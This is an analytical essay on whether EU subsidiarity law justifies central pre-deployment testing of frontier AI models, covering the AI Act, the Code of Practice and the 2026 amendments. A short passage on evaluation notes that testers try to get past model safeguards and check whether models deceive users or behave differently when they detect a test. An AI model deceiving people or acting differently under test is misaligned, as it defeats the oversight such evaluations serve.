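# Does the EU subsidiarity test justify central pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models?

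## The subsidiarity test and what pre-deployment testing consists of

Subsidiarity is the principle of European Union law that governs whether the Union or its Member States should act in a field where both have the power to. Under the test in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the Union may act only where the Member States cannot sufficiently achieve an aim and where, because of the scale or effects of the action, the Union can achieve it better. Lawyers and officials have argued over how this test applies to tobacco advertising, media ownership and inland shipping. Few writers seem to have applied it to the testing of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

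Developers and some governments test frontier AI models before release to find out whether they could help someone, for example, build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. When a company puts a model online in one Member State, users in the others can usually access it the same day, so its potential harms also cross borders. This seems to support central action, but cross-border harm does not obviously satisfy both conditions of the treaty's subsidiarity test. Testing also involves several tasks, and the same body need not do them all.

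The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, a military term for help that stays in the background. Schütze's *Subsidiarity after Lisbon* (2009) traces the idea from Catholic social teaching into German constitutional law and then into the European treaties. The Single European Act of 1986 applied it only to environmental law, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a general principle.

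### Conferral, subsidiarity, proportionality

Article 5, one of the treaty's *Common Provisions*, sets out three principles. Under conferral, the Union may act only within the powers that the Member States have given it in the Treaties, and every other power stays with them. Subsidiarity governs whether the Union should use a power it has. Proportionality limits the content and form of Union action to what the objective requires. The UK Government's *Review of the Balance of Competences* (2014) put the sequence as three questions: can the EU act, should it, and if so how? The order matters because subsidiarity, under Article 5(3), cannot give the Union a power that the Treaties withhold, however badly the Member States handle a problem.

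The subsidiarity test applies only outside the Union's exclusive competences, which are the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, the common commercial policy, and certain international agreements. The internal market, the competence that matters most for AI, is shared. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is an internal-market measure. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a draft that amends the Act, cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union align national laws for the sake of that market. A Union law on frontier testing with the same legal basis would therefore have to pass the subsidiarity test. People have occasionally argued that internal-market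 measures are exempt because they fall under an exclusive competence. Gráinne de Búrca, in *Fleshing out the subsidiarity concept*, calls that argument untenable where a measure is plainly also about something else, such as public health or culture, and this would be true of a law on testing models for weapons-related abilities.

The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that, where competence is shared, Member States may act only to the extent that the Union has not. A Union law on testing could therefore stop a national government from running its own scheme, depending on how much of the field the law covered.

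### The two conditions

Article 5(3) allows Union action "only if and in so far as" two conditions are met. The insufficiency condition is that the Member States cannot sufficiently achieve the objectives of the proposed action, whether centrally or through their regions and localities. The better-achievement condition is that the Union can achieve them better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

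Both conditions must hold, and one can hold without the other. Suppose the Union could build a better testing laboratory than any Member State has, but the national laboratories were good enough. The better-achievement condition would hold and the insufficiency condition would fail, so the Union should not act. If no Member State had enough qualified testers and the Union could not recruit them either, national action would be insufficient, but Union action would be no better. The European Committee of the Regions' *Practical guide on monitoring compliance with the subsidiarity principle* (2024) reads the article as a presumption in favour of the Member States, which means that whoever wants central action has to justify it.

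The Lisbon Treaty changed the words that link the Member States' inability to achieve the objectives sufficiently with the Union's ability to achieve them better. The Maastricht version, which Schütze quotes, has "and can therefore", while the present text has "but can rather". Under the old wording, a lawyer might have argued that national failure simply implies Union success. The new wording makes that inference harder, though a change of two or three words is weak support for any argument.

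The subsidiarity test measures national and Union action against the objectives of the proposed action, so whoever drafts those objectives has some influence on the result. National institutes might be able to ensure that every government knows what a new model can do, but by definition they cannot make one uniform release decision for the whole Union. De Búrca therefore wants the institutions to state the precise aim before they compare levels of government.

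The words "in so far as" make the test a matter of degree. If the Union satisfies it for only part of a scheme, it should take on only that part.

The article also leaves open what counts as achievement "by the Member States". Under the Commission's checklist, which the Committee of the Regions reprints, the test is whether the Member States could reach the objective "acting alone", but the word "alone" does not appear in the treaty article. The difference is large for testing because national institutes could agree to accept one another's results (mutual recognition). If such cooperation counts as national action, the insufficiency condition becomes much harder to meet.

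### From the Amsterdam guidelines to Protocol No 2

In 1997 the governments tried to make the conditions more concrete. The Amsterdam Protocol, which the archive CVCE publishes as *Protocol (No 30) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (1997), stated outright that both conditions must hold and gave three guidelines for examining them:

- the issue has transnational aspects that Member States cannot satisfactorily regulate;
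- national action alone, or a lack of Community action, would conflict with the Treaty or otherwise significantly damage Member States' interests;
- action at Community level would bring clear benefits of scale or effect compared with national action.

Frontier models easily meet the first half of the opening guideline, which asks for a transnational aspect. A lax test in one country would be a good example of what lawyers and economists call a spillover, a harm or benefit from one state's action or inaction that falls on another. The second half requires that the Member States cannot satisfactorily regulate that aspect themselves. De Búrca considers this guideline the most concrete but still warns against relying on it. Insubstantial or speculative cross-border effects can serve as a pretext, and the nature and extent of even real ones have to be weighed against the drawbacks of uniformity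 and the loss of decisions closer to citizens. She finds the guideline on Treaty conflicts circular, because almost any difference between national laws can be called a distortion of competition, and she thinks the one on clear benefits mostly repeats the Treaty. She concludes that the guidelines restate a political question without supplying legal criteria to answer it.

The same protocol required the Community to leave as much room for national decisions as the aim of its action allowed. It also described subsidiarity as dynamic, meaning that Community action could expand where circumstances required it and shrink or stop where it was no longer justified. Because frontier AI changes every few months, a division of testing between the EU and member states that suits one generation of models may not suit the next.

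The Lisbon Treaty replaced the Amsterdam Protocol with *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity*, in EUR-Lex's consolidated text (2016). The new protocol dropped the three guidelines and introduced a duty to explain. Every draft legislative act should contain a detailed statement that lets others appraise its compliance, and the case for Union action must rest on "qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators". The Amsterdam Protocol had already required indicators in nearly the same words. Lisbon added the detailed statement and, more importantly, the role of national parliaments.

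The Commission noted in a 2018 communication (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2018)703*, 2018) that the protocol no longer contained the Amsterdam criteria but that its own guidance on lawmaking still did. The current checklist asks whether the problem has cross-border aspects and whether these can be quantified, whether national action or Union inaction would significantly damage other Member States, and whether acting at Union level would bring economies of scale.

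Two cases in the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) illustrate such evidence. For a directive on river information services, the Commission relied on cross-border effects, noting that more than 75% of inland navigation in the EU crosses a border. For the space programme, it relied on scale, arguing that no single country could afford a large programme or achieve significant results alone. Both kinds of evidence might apply to frontier testing. The share of a model's users who live outside the developer's home state would indicate cross-border effects, and the cost of a competent testing team compared with national budgets would indicate scale. Neither figure would be conclusive. The Swedish parliament, for example, objected to the river directive on subsidiarity grounds despite the 75% figure.

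### How national parliaments object

Any national parliament, or either chamber of one, has eight weeks after receiving a draft legislative act to send a reasoned opinion explaining why it believes the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, for a total of 54. The consequences depend on how many votes the objections represent.

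| Votes behind the objections | Effect |
|---|---|
| One third (18 of 54) | "Yellow card": the proposer must review the draft, then maintains, amends or withdraws it and gives reasons |
| One quarter (14 of 54), for drafts on police cooperation or criminal justice | The same |
| A simple majority (28 of 54), under the ordinary legislative procedure | "Orange card": the Commission must review the draft and, if it keeps it, justify this to the European Parliament and the Council, either of which can then stop it |

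Under Protocol No 2, the Council can stop a draft at the orange-card stage if 55% of its members find a breach, and the European Parliament can do so by a simple majority of those voting. National parliaments have no "red card", or veto. Schütze approves, because he thinks a veto would have entangled the two levels of government even further. But he finds it odd that it is harder for the Council to block a proposal for breaching subsidiarity than for being a bad proposal.

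According to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, parliaments have shown the yellow card three times and never the orange card. In 2012 they objected to a proposed regulation on the right to take collective action. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity but withdrew it for lack of political support. Parliaments objected to the proposals for a European Public Prosecutor's Office in 2013 and for rules on workers posted abroad in 2016, and the Commission kept both. Objections are fairly rare. Of the 252 opinions that national parliaments sent the Commission in 2024, 14 were reasoned opinions. The conference of the parliaments' European affairs committees has asked for a lower yellow-card threshold. Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports the Commission's reply that this would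 take a new treaty.

The register of the European Parliament (2021) for the AI Act proposal lists comments from seven national parliaments or chambers, including the German Bundesrat and both Czech houses, but marks none as a reasoned opinion. The Commission's report for 2021, in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)366* (2022), shows that all 16 reasoned opinions of that year were on other subjects: climate, health, migration, minimum wages and VAT. The lack of reasoned opinions does not amount to national consent to central testing of frontier models, because the April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and Council added that chapter during the negotiations, whereas the eight weeks for submitting reasoned opinions run from the draft. The Commission complained in 2018 that the two legislators seldom assess their own large amendments for subsidiarity.

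Protocol No 2 also limits the parliamentary check to draft legislative acts. The check does not cover the detailed rules that the Commission later adopts under powers delegated by a law. A statute might require only that developers have their models evaluated, and leave the methods, the evaluators and the pass mark to those rules. No national parliament could then formally object on subsidiarity grounds to much of what determines how models are tested. Member States can still challenge the parent law before the Court of Justice, for themselves or on behalf of their parliaments.

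### What testers examine before release

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. Testers assess how much the model would help a malicious user make a biological or chemical weapon, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, and whether it can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without supervision. They use sets of expert questions, simulated computer networks for the model to attack, and sometimes trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. To test the safeguards, they try to get past the training and filters meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Many also examine the model's behavior, such as whether it deceives users or acts differently when it detects a test.

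A failed attempt to bring out an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because better prompts, better tools or another week of work might have succeeded. The result therefore depends on the tester's skill and time as well as on the model, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions.

Developers do most pre-deployment testing themselves. They also invite outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models, as well as government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. In November 2024 those two government bodies, then both called AI safety institutes, published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model before its release for biological, cyber and software-development abilities and for the strength of its safeguards.

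What an outside tester can learn depends on the access the developer gives. The most basic access lets the tester send prompts to the version customers will get. A refusal is then hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Testing a version without refusals and filters removes that doubt. A tester who is allowed to train the model further can check whether a determined user could restore an ability the developer had suppressed. This matters a great deal if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A tester who has the weights, or can observe the model's internal workings as it runs, can look for signs that it recognises the test. Documents and conversations with engineers help at every stage. Deeper access also raises the security risk, since any copy of the weights held outside the company could be stolen.

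### Four tasks

The question of who should test frontier models covers four separate tasks. The first is to set the test standard, which specifies which abilities to examine, by what methods, with how much effort, and how much danger is acceptable. The second is to run the tests. The third is to decide what follows from the results, which could be release, release with stronger safeguards, delay or refusal. The fourth is to share the results with the authorities that need them while withholding details that would help an attacker.

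Writing the test protocol, running the tests, deciding on release and sharing the findings could each happen at a different level. For example, before a company in Paris releases a model, a French institute could run biological tests on the company's premises, using a protocol written by an international standards body and staff who hold French security clearance. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could then read the report and decide whether the model may go on sale in the Union. The French institute could pass the full findings to its counterparts in other Member States under an agreement among the institutes themselves. Union staff could as easily run the tests, with each government deciding for its own territory.

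Article 5(3) gives some support for applying the subsidiarity test to each of the four tasks separately. The words "in so far as" suggest this. Proportionality also supports it, because if a common standard were enough to make national tests reliable, a central laboratory would exceed what the objective requires. De Búrca read the Amsterdam Protocol similarly, as a move away from assigning whole policy fields to one level and towards sharing the work within them. Someone who favours central testing can reply that the tasks depend on each other, since the body that decides on a release will want to trust the tests and may trust only its own. That is a fair point, but it is a claim about how testing works and needs evidence.

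## What EU law already centralises for frontier models

Under the AI Act, developers test their own frontier models, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, and national authorities mostly assist. Developers do not need a public authority's permission to release a model. Central pre-deployment testing would therefore be a new task for the EU, though the Commission could build it on powers it already holds.

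*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model because Member States enforce most of the Act's other rules. Those rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model is a component that many companies can build into their systems. The Act treats the two separately, so a power to inspect or test systems does not automatically extend to models.

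Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Developers test their own models

Article 51 defines a model with systemic risk as one with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This presumption applies without any test of the model. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

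Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company usually plans the size of a training run in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model well before its release. However, the developer is only giving notice and can go ahead without waiting for an answer.

Article 53 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models of every size. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires most developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has systemic risk.

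The duties most relevant to testing are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The evaluation must follow standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. According to the Act's preamble, developers should do this work above all before a model first goes on the market, and the testing can be internal or done by independent outsiders. EU law therefore already requires pre-deployment testing but lets developers do it themselves.

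These rules apply to any company that places a model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. The Future of Life Institute thinks they might also reach a developer that sells its model only outside Europe, if another company builds the model into a product it sells in the Union. No court has confirmed this reading. A model that a laboratory uses only internally will generally fall outside the rules, however capable it is, because the duties depend on a model being placed on the market.

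### The Code of Practice

A duty to follow the state of the art leaves open which biological questions a company should put to a model and how long it should spend trying to get past the model's safeguards. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office's support and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is meant for models with systemic risk.

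A company that signs this chapter agrees to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report sets out how the company evaluated the model, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. The AI Office can therefore receive the full report after the model's release, and even a punctual report leaves it little time to react beforehand.

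Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own testers, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model with respect to the risk in question. It can also do without them if it began searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Normally the company chooses the evaluators, which can be private firms. The Code therefore reduces the developer's control over testing but does not guarantee any national or European public body a role in it.

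Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show their compliance in another way. The Commission has promised in its guidelines to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and to give them "increased trust". This gives companies a reason to sign and gives the Code more practical influence than its legal status suggests.

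That legal status weakened in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding implementing act. According to its preamble, the codes have limited legal effect and give companies no presumption that they comply with the law. The Commission still assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European AI Board, on which each Member State has one representative. The standard for testing frontier models is therefore already European, but it is voluntary, and national governments advise on it.

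### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models and enforce their obligations. It acts through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information from the developer | It may also ask on behalf of the scientific panel, where this is necessary and proportionate |
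| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it | To check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Request steps to comply, measures to reduce risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Risk-reduction measures require an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level |
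| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, supplying deficient information, ignoring a requested measure or denying access |

Article 92 of the AI Act is the closest current law comes to a central testing power. The AI Office could run its own biological or cyber tests on a frontier model, or hire experts to run them, and a developer that refused access would risk a fine. But the Commission has to decide on each evaluation individually. It does not have to test every new model, and developers do not have to wait for a test before release. To evaluate a model only for compliance, the Commission must first have requested information and found the answers insufficient. It can investigate systemic risk without that step.

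Article 93 centralises the decision on how to act on test results, at least once a model is on the market. The Commission can request that a company withdraw a model from the entire Union, and a company that ignores the request can be fined. National authorities have no equivalent power under this part of the Act, but they can ask the Commission to use Articles 91 to 93 if this is necessary and proportionate for their own work.

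The Act also gives outsiders some ways to prompt the Commission to act. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the definition of systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel can issue the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build on a model can file complaints. Private citizens can complain to a national authority about breaches of the Act, and the Future of Life Institute argues that this might include breaches by model developers, though the wording is ambiguous.

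The rules on sharing information are more limited. Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can obtain that information from the AI Office. This helps an authority that already has a case open, but it does not give the 27 national governments a right to see the test results of each new frontier model. A health or interior ministry would presumably want those results before a dangerous model reached the country's citizens.

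The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. These requests oblige a company to hand over evidence but involve no testing by the Commission. The AI Office has also held a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer's organisation. Embedded evaluators could examine a model while the company is still building it and find problems that a later request for documents would miss. The Act does not require developers to host them, so for now the arrangement depends on developers' consent or on what they accept under the Code.

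### How the legislators justified these powers

The Act's preamble addresses subsidiarity only in *Recital 176*. The recital gives the Act's objective as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. It then repeats the two conditions of Article 5(3) without giving evidence for either.

The recital's breadth is a greater problem than its brevity, which is common in EU regulations. The same sentence has to justify the ban on social scoring, the rules for recruitment software and the Commission's power to withdraw a frontier model, although the treaty's words "in so far as" call for a separate answer for each. Its objective also includes the functioning of a market that spans all Member States, which they could hardly achieve separately. De Búrca's demand for a precise aim applies here. If the aim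 were to "detect dangerous biological capabilities before release", one could at least ask whether a national institute could do it.

Recital 162 of the AI Act gives a more specific reason. It assigns supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission in order to "make best use of the centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". This is an argument for the better-achievement condition, since specialists in frontier models are scarce and a single team that sees every model can learn from each case. The recital does not address the insufficiency condition, because it does not explain why national authorities, separately or together, could not do the job well enough. As Marcelin points out, national authorities already enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's privacy law, and cooperate through a "one-stop shop" when a case crosses borders. The recital does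 not compare central supervision with this alternative.

The reference to existing expertise is also somewhat circular. The Union has central expertise in frontier models largely because it created an office for them, so the expertise cannot by itself explain the decision to create the office. It is a better reason for leaving the work with an office that already exists and performs well. The recital is about supervision and enforcement, so someone could accept all of it and still think that the office should check developers' tests instead of running its own.

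Protocol No 2 requires the detailed statement to be in the draft law, which for the AI Act dates from April 2021. The draft's second recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, argued that AI systems circulate easily throughout the Union and that some Member States were already exploring their own rules. It said that different national rules could fragment the internal market and leave companies unsure of the law. The draft's explanatory memorandum made a similar case and added that national approaches would be ineffective in protecting safety and fundamental rights across the Union, and that only common action could protect the Union's "digital sovereignty".

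This argument reasonably supports common EU rules. A company that had to satisfy 27 incompatible AI laws would face real costs, and people in the most permissive country would have less protection. But authorities in each Member State can apply common rules, and the 2021 draft left most enforcement to them, with a European board to coordinate their work. The draft's subsidiarity statement therefore justified European legislation with largely national supervision. It could not have justified exclusive supervision of frontier models by the Commission, because the draft did not propose that.

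Those powers were added during the negotiations, together with the chapter on general-purpose models. The only support for them in the final Act is the general formula in recital 176 and one sentence of reasoning in recital 162. Neither is a new subsidiarity assessment, and the institutions seem not to have made a separate one for the added chapter. The protocol does not clearly require one, since its duty to explain applies to drafts, so this is more a gap in the procedure than a breach of it. As a result, the institutions have argued subsidiarity least for the most centralised part of the AI Act.

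The Commission had another opportunity to address subsidiarity in November 2025, when it proposed the amendments that became Regulation 2026/1744. The Estonian Government Office circulated the proposal to ministries (Riigikantselei, *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, 2025). In a two-sentence section on subsidiarity, the Commission argued that the AI Act "was adopted at EU level", so amendments to it "need to be made at EU level".

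Only the Union can change a Union law, even to hand a task back to the Member States, but this settles only who can amend the Act. The proposal moved the supervision of many AI systems away from national authorities, and a subsidiarity statement should give the reasons for that transfer. If the Commission's two sentences were enough, the Union would have to pass the test only once in each field, and every later transfer of power would pass automatically.

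The Commission also decided against an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. An accompanying staff document covered costs and stakeholders' views, and the proposal estimated that reducing administrative burden would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That estimate does not show whether the AI Office would supervise better than national authorities, and the Commission could surely have compared centralised supervision with another policy option.

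### What the 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

Regulation 2026/1744 has applied in part since 27 July 2026. It left the Commission's exclusive power over models as it was and enlarged the AI Office's power over systems. The AI Office is now the only authority that can enforce the Act in two situations:

- a system runs on a general-purpose model, and the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both;
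- a system is part of, or itself constitutes, a very large online platform or search engine that the Union has designated under its Digital Services Act.

For instance, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot when a frontier developer offers a chatbot based on its own model, but a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that an unrelated software company builds on the same model. The AI Office also supervises companies that use a system without having developed it, but only if they belong to the same group as its developer. National authorities supervise all other users.

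National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even where one company developed both model and system. These are AI in products that fall under listed European safety laws, such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and those for the administration of justice. These exceptions apply only to the rule on jointly developed models and systems, and the rule on large platforms has none. According to the preamble, responsibility should remain national above all where specialised supervision already exists. This resembles subsidiarity reasoning because it depends on who is already competent in the field, although the European Parliament and Council do not present it in those terms.

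None of the regulation's 47 recitals contains an express subsidiarity argument. Several cite reasons that would fit the better-achievement condition, including coherence and effectiveness, the "reach and impacts" of systems built on general-purpose models, and the potential of large platforms to cause complex harm to society. The preamble also mentions that many Member States were late in setting up their authorities, which could have been used as evidence that national action was insufficient. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. But the legislators used the delays to explain the heavy burden on companies and to postpone other rules, not to justify the transfer of supervision.

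The AI Office also gained stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not reconsider whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. The AI Office can also fine companies and add daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

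Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can request information, access to the model and corrective measures, but the Act gives it no matching right of entry for models. The difference may matter less than it appears to, because most frontier developers also sell systems based on their own models, and the AI Office could inspect them as suppliers of those systems. But the right of entry applies only within the Union, and a developer's main laboratory may be in California.

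Member States keep some influence over the systems they no longer supervise. The AI Office must notify a country's national authority before it restricts a system in that country's market, and it must pass on reports of serious incidents to the authority where the company or its representative is based. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. A company that releases a new model every few months could release another in that time.

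The amendment's new Article 75(1e) also makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain systems before they go on the market. It covers only high-risk systems under the Office's supervision that need a third-party assessment under the Act's existing rules. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems currently require such an assessment. The test could therefore apply to a face-recognition system that a developer built on its own model, but it would not apply to the model itself or to the model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

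The Commission must entrust these tests to notified bodies, so the AI Office will not do the testing either. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities have designated to assess products. In these tests they act on the Commission's behalf, the company pays them directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. This is the AI Act's clearest example of the Union taking responsibility for a test's result while organisations in the Member States carry out the test. It weakens the claim that a central authority must do its own testing before it can rely on the findings, though checking a face-recognition system against a written standard is much easier than finding out what a frontier model can do.

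The AI Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test systems for a limited time before release. It is open to systems that the AI Office supervises, and smaller companies get priority. Each Member State must have at least one sandbox, or share one, by August 2027. Companies enter a sandbox to get help with the rules, so it cannot replace a test that they might fail.

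### What national parliaments said

The 2025 proposal gave national parliaments a chance to comment on centralisation under the AI Act. Their opinions are only indirectly relevant to frontier models, because the proposal left the Commission's powers over models unchanged.

The most useful parliamentary assessment comes from Italy. In the Camera dei Deputati's *Documento approvato dalla XIV Commissione nell'ambito della verifica di sussidiarietà* (2026), the lower house's committee on European affairs concluded that the proposal complied with subsidiarity. MediaLaws' *Italian Parliament’s Observations on the EU Digital Omnibus Package* correctly reports that the committee found no issues on that point, but the committee was quite critical of how the Commission had reached the same conclusion. It called the Commission's reasoning partly "tautological", since the fact that a proposal amends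 existing Union law does not show that the Union needs to act. It said the Commission should have considered the content and extent of the changes. The committee also found that the reasoning did not meet Protocol No 2's requirement for indicators, and it thought the lack of a full impact assessment conflicted with the same provision.

The committee nevertheless welcomed the transfer of supervision to the AI Office, on condition that Member States kept a significant role in governing the Act. This position is coherent, because a parliament can believe that the Union is the right level and still object that the Commission has not shown it. But the opinion illustrates how little consequence the Commission faces for a poor justification, since the committee agreed with the outcome and so had no breach to object to.

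Other chambers concentrated on the merits. The Czech Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) raised no subsidiarity objection and did not comment on the AI Office's new powers. The senators worried that companies could abuse a plan to exempt some systems from registration based on the companies' own assessments. They preferred simpler registration, which the final regulation provides. The Polish Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026), from its committee on European affairs, also raised no subsidiarity objection. The committee asked that clearer rules not come with delays or lower standards. The final regulation did delay the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

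The Council of the European Union filed both texts as opinions on subsidiarity and proportionality, although neither assesses at what level supervision should take place. It gave the same label to opinions it received in March 2026 from the Portuguese Parliament, the Romanian Senate, the Dutch Senate and the Czech Chamber of Deputies. Counting such documents would therefore be a poor way to measure how closely parliaments examined the transfer of power.

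## The case that the test justifies central testing

Supporters of a European evaluator have made most of the points that a subsidiarity case for central testing would need, but in speeches, action plans and open letters. Nobody seems to have assembled these points into an argument under Article 5(3). That argument would also need a precise objective and some general subsidiarity reasoning to fill the gaps. A plausible objective is that a competent team tests every frontier model before people in the Union can use it.

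On the insufficiency condition, the argument would run:

1. A model that a company releases in one Member State is available in all the others at almost the same time. (Empirical)
2. If one state's testers are lax, or it has none, a dangerous model can therefore reach people in all 27. (Empirical, and dependent on how the scheme works)
3. A state that tests strictly cannot keep out the effects of a model that another state let through. (Empirical)
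4. Few Member States can hire enough skilled evaluators. (Empirical)
5. The Member States therefore cannot sufficiently achieve the objective. (A judgement about what is sufficient)

On the better-achievement condition, it would continue:

6. One test of a model can give all 27 governments the results they need. (Empirical)
7. One body that acts for the whole market can get more out of a handful of developers than 27 bodies can separately. (Empirical)
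8. Developers would face one procedure, which saves time and limits how many outsiders get deep access to a model. (Empirical as to the size of the saving)
9. The scale and effects of testing therefore make the Union better placed to do it. (A judgement)

Even if both conditions hold, central testing must still satisfy conferral and proportionality.

### Why national testing might not be enough

The cross-border premises are the easiest to accept. Someone in Lisbon could use a model to attack a hospital in Vienna, and blocking the model in Austria would not have stopped them. In May 2026, a European Parliament committee debated Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal MEP, warned that such systems could enable large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.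 Open models make a national ban even less useful, because anyone can copy the weights once a developer has published them. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission expects criminals to gain easier access to frontier abilities as open models improve.

One lax tester could expose everyone if a pass from any one national institute opened the whole Union market. The danger would be much smaller if any institute could hold up a release for the whole Union, because the strictest tester would then prevail. No Member State licenses frontier models today, so a developer cannot shop around for an easy licence.

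The law firm CMS comes closest to stating the insufficiency condition directly, in a note on the 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. It explains the AI Office's new powers over certain AI systems by calling those systems "systemic, cross-border and often complex, making fragmented national oversight ineffective". CMS was writing about finished systems, but its reasoning also applies to models, since one model can be used in many systems. However, CMS offers no evidence, and fragmented oversight is ineffective more or less by definition. The dispute is about whether coordinated national oversight would also fail.

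The shortage of evaluators gives supporters an argument that doesn't rely on cross-border harm. Chris Canal runs the evaluation company EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and British governments. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), he recalls people on the British government side who resigned at two weeks' notice or less and then had "a great position at OpenAI". If Britain has trouble keeping its evaluators, Latvia or Slovenia will presumably find it harder. This is one executive's anecdote, though, and OpenAI could just as easily hire people away from the AI Office.

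Britain is also the best counterexample. The Record describes its AI Security Institute as a reference point for state evaluation of frontier systems, and the Commission has committed the AI Office to take part in an evaluation network that the institute coordinates. One country has therefore built what the Union wants to build, and France or Germany could probably do the same. The evidence supports the claim that few Member States can test frontier models well, but not that none can.

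If each Member State has to manage alone, as the Commission's checklist suggests, a shortage of evaluators in most of them does much to meet the insufficiency condition. But if states may rely on each other's tests, two or three good institutes might be enough for all 27. Supporters of central testing therefore need either the narrow reading of the treaty, in which each state must manage alone, or a reason to expect cooperation to fail. Their best reason is probably that a government that pays for a first-class institute bears the whole cost while 26 others share the benefit, so each has an incentive to wait for another to pay.

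### What a single tester would add

A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is the same in Finland as in Greece, so testers mostly need to measure it only once. But a model might refuse a harmful request in English and answer it in Maltese, and national power grids may run on different software. A central team could cover these cases, but it would need help from people who know the language or the grid.

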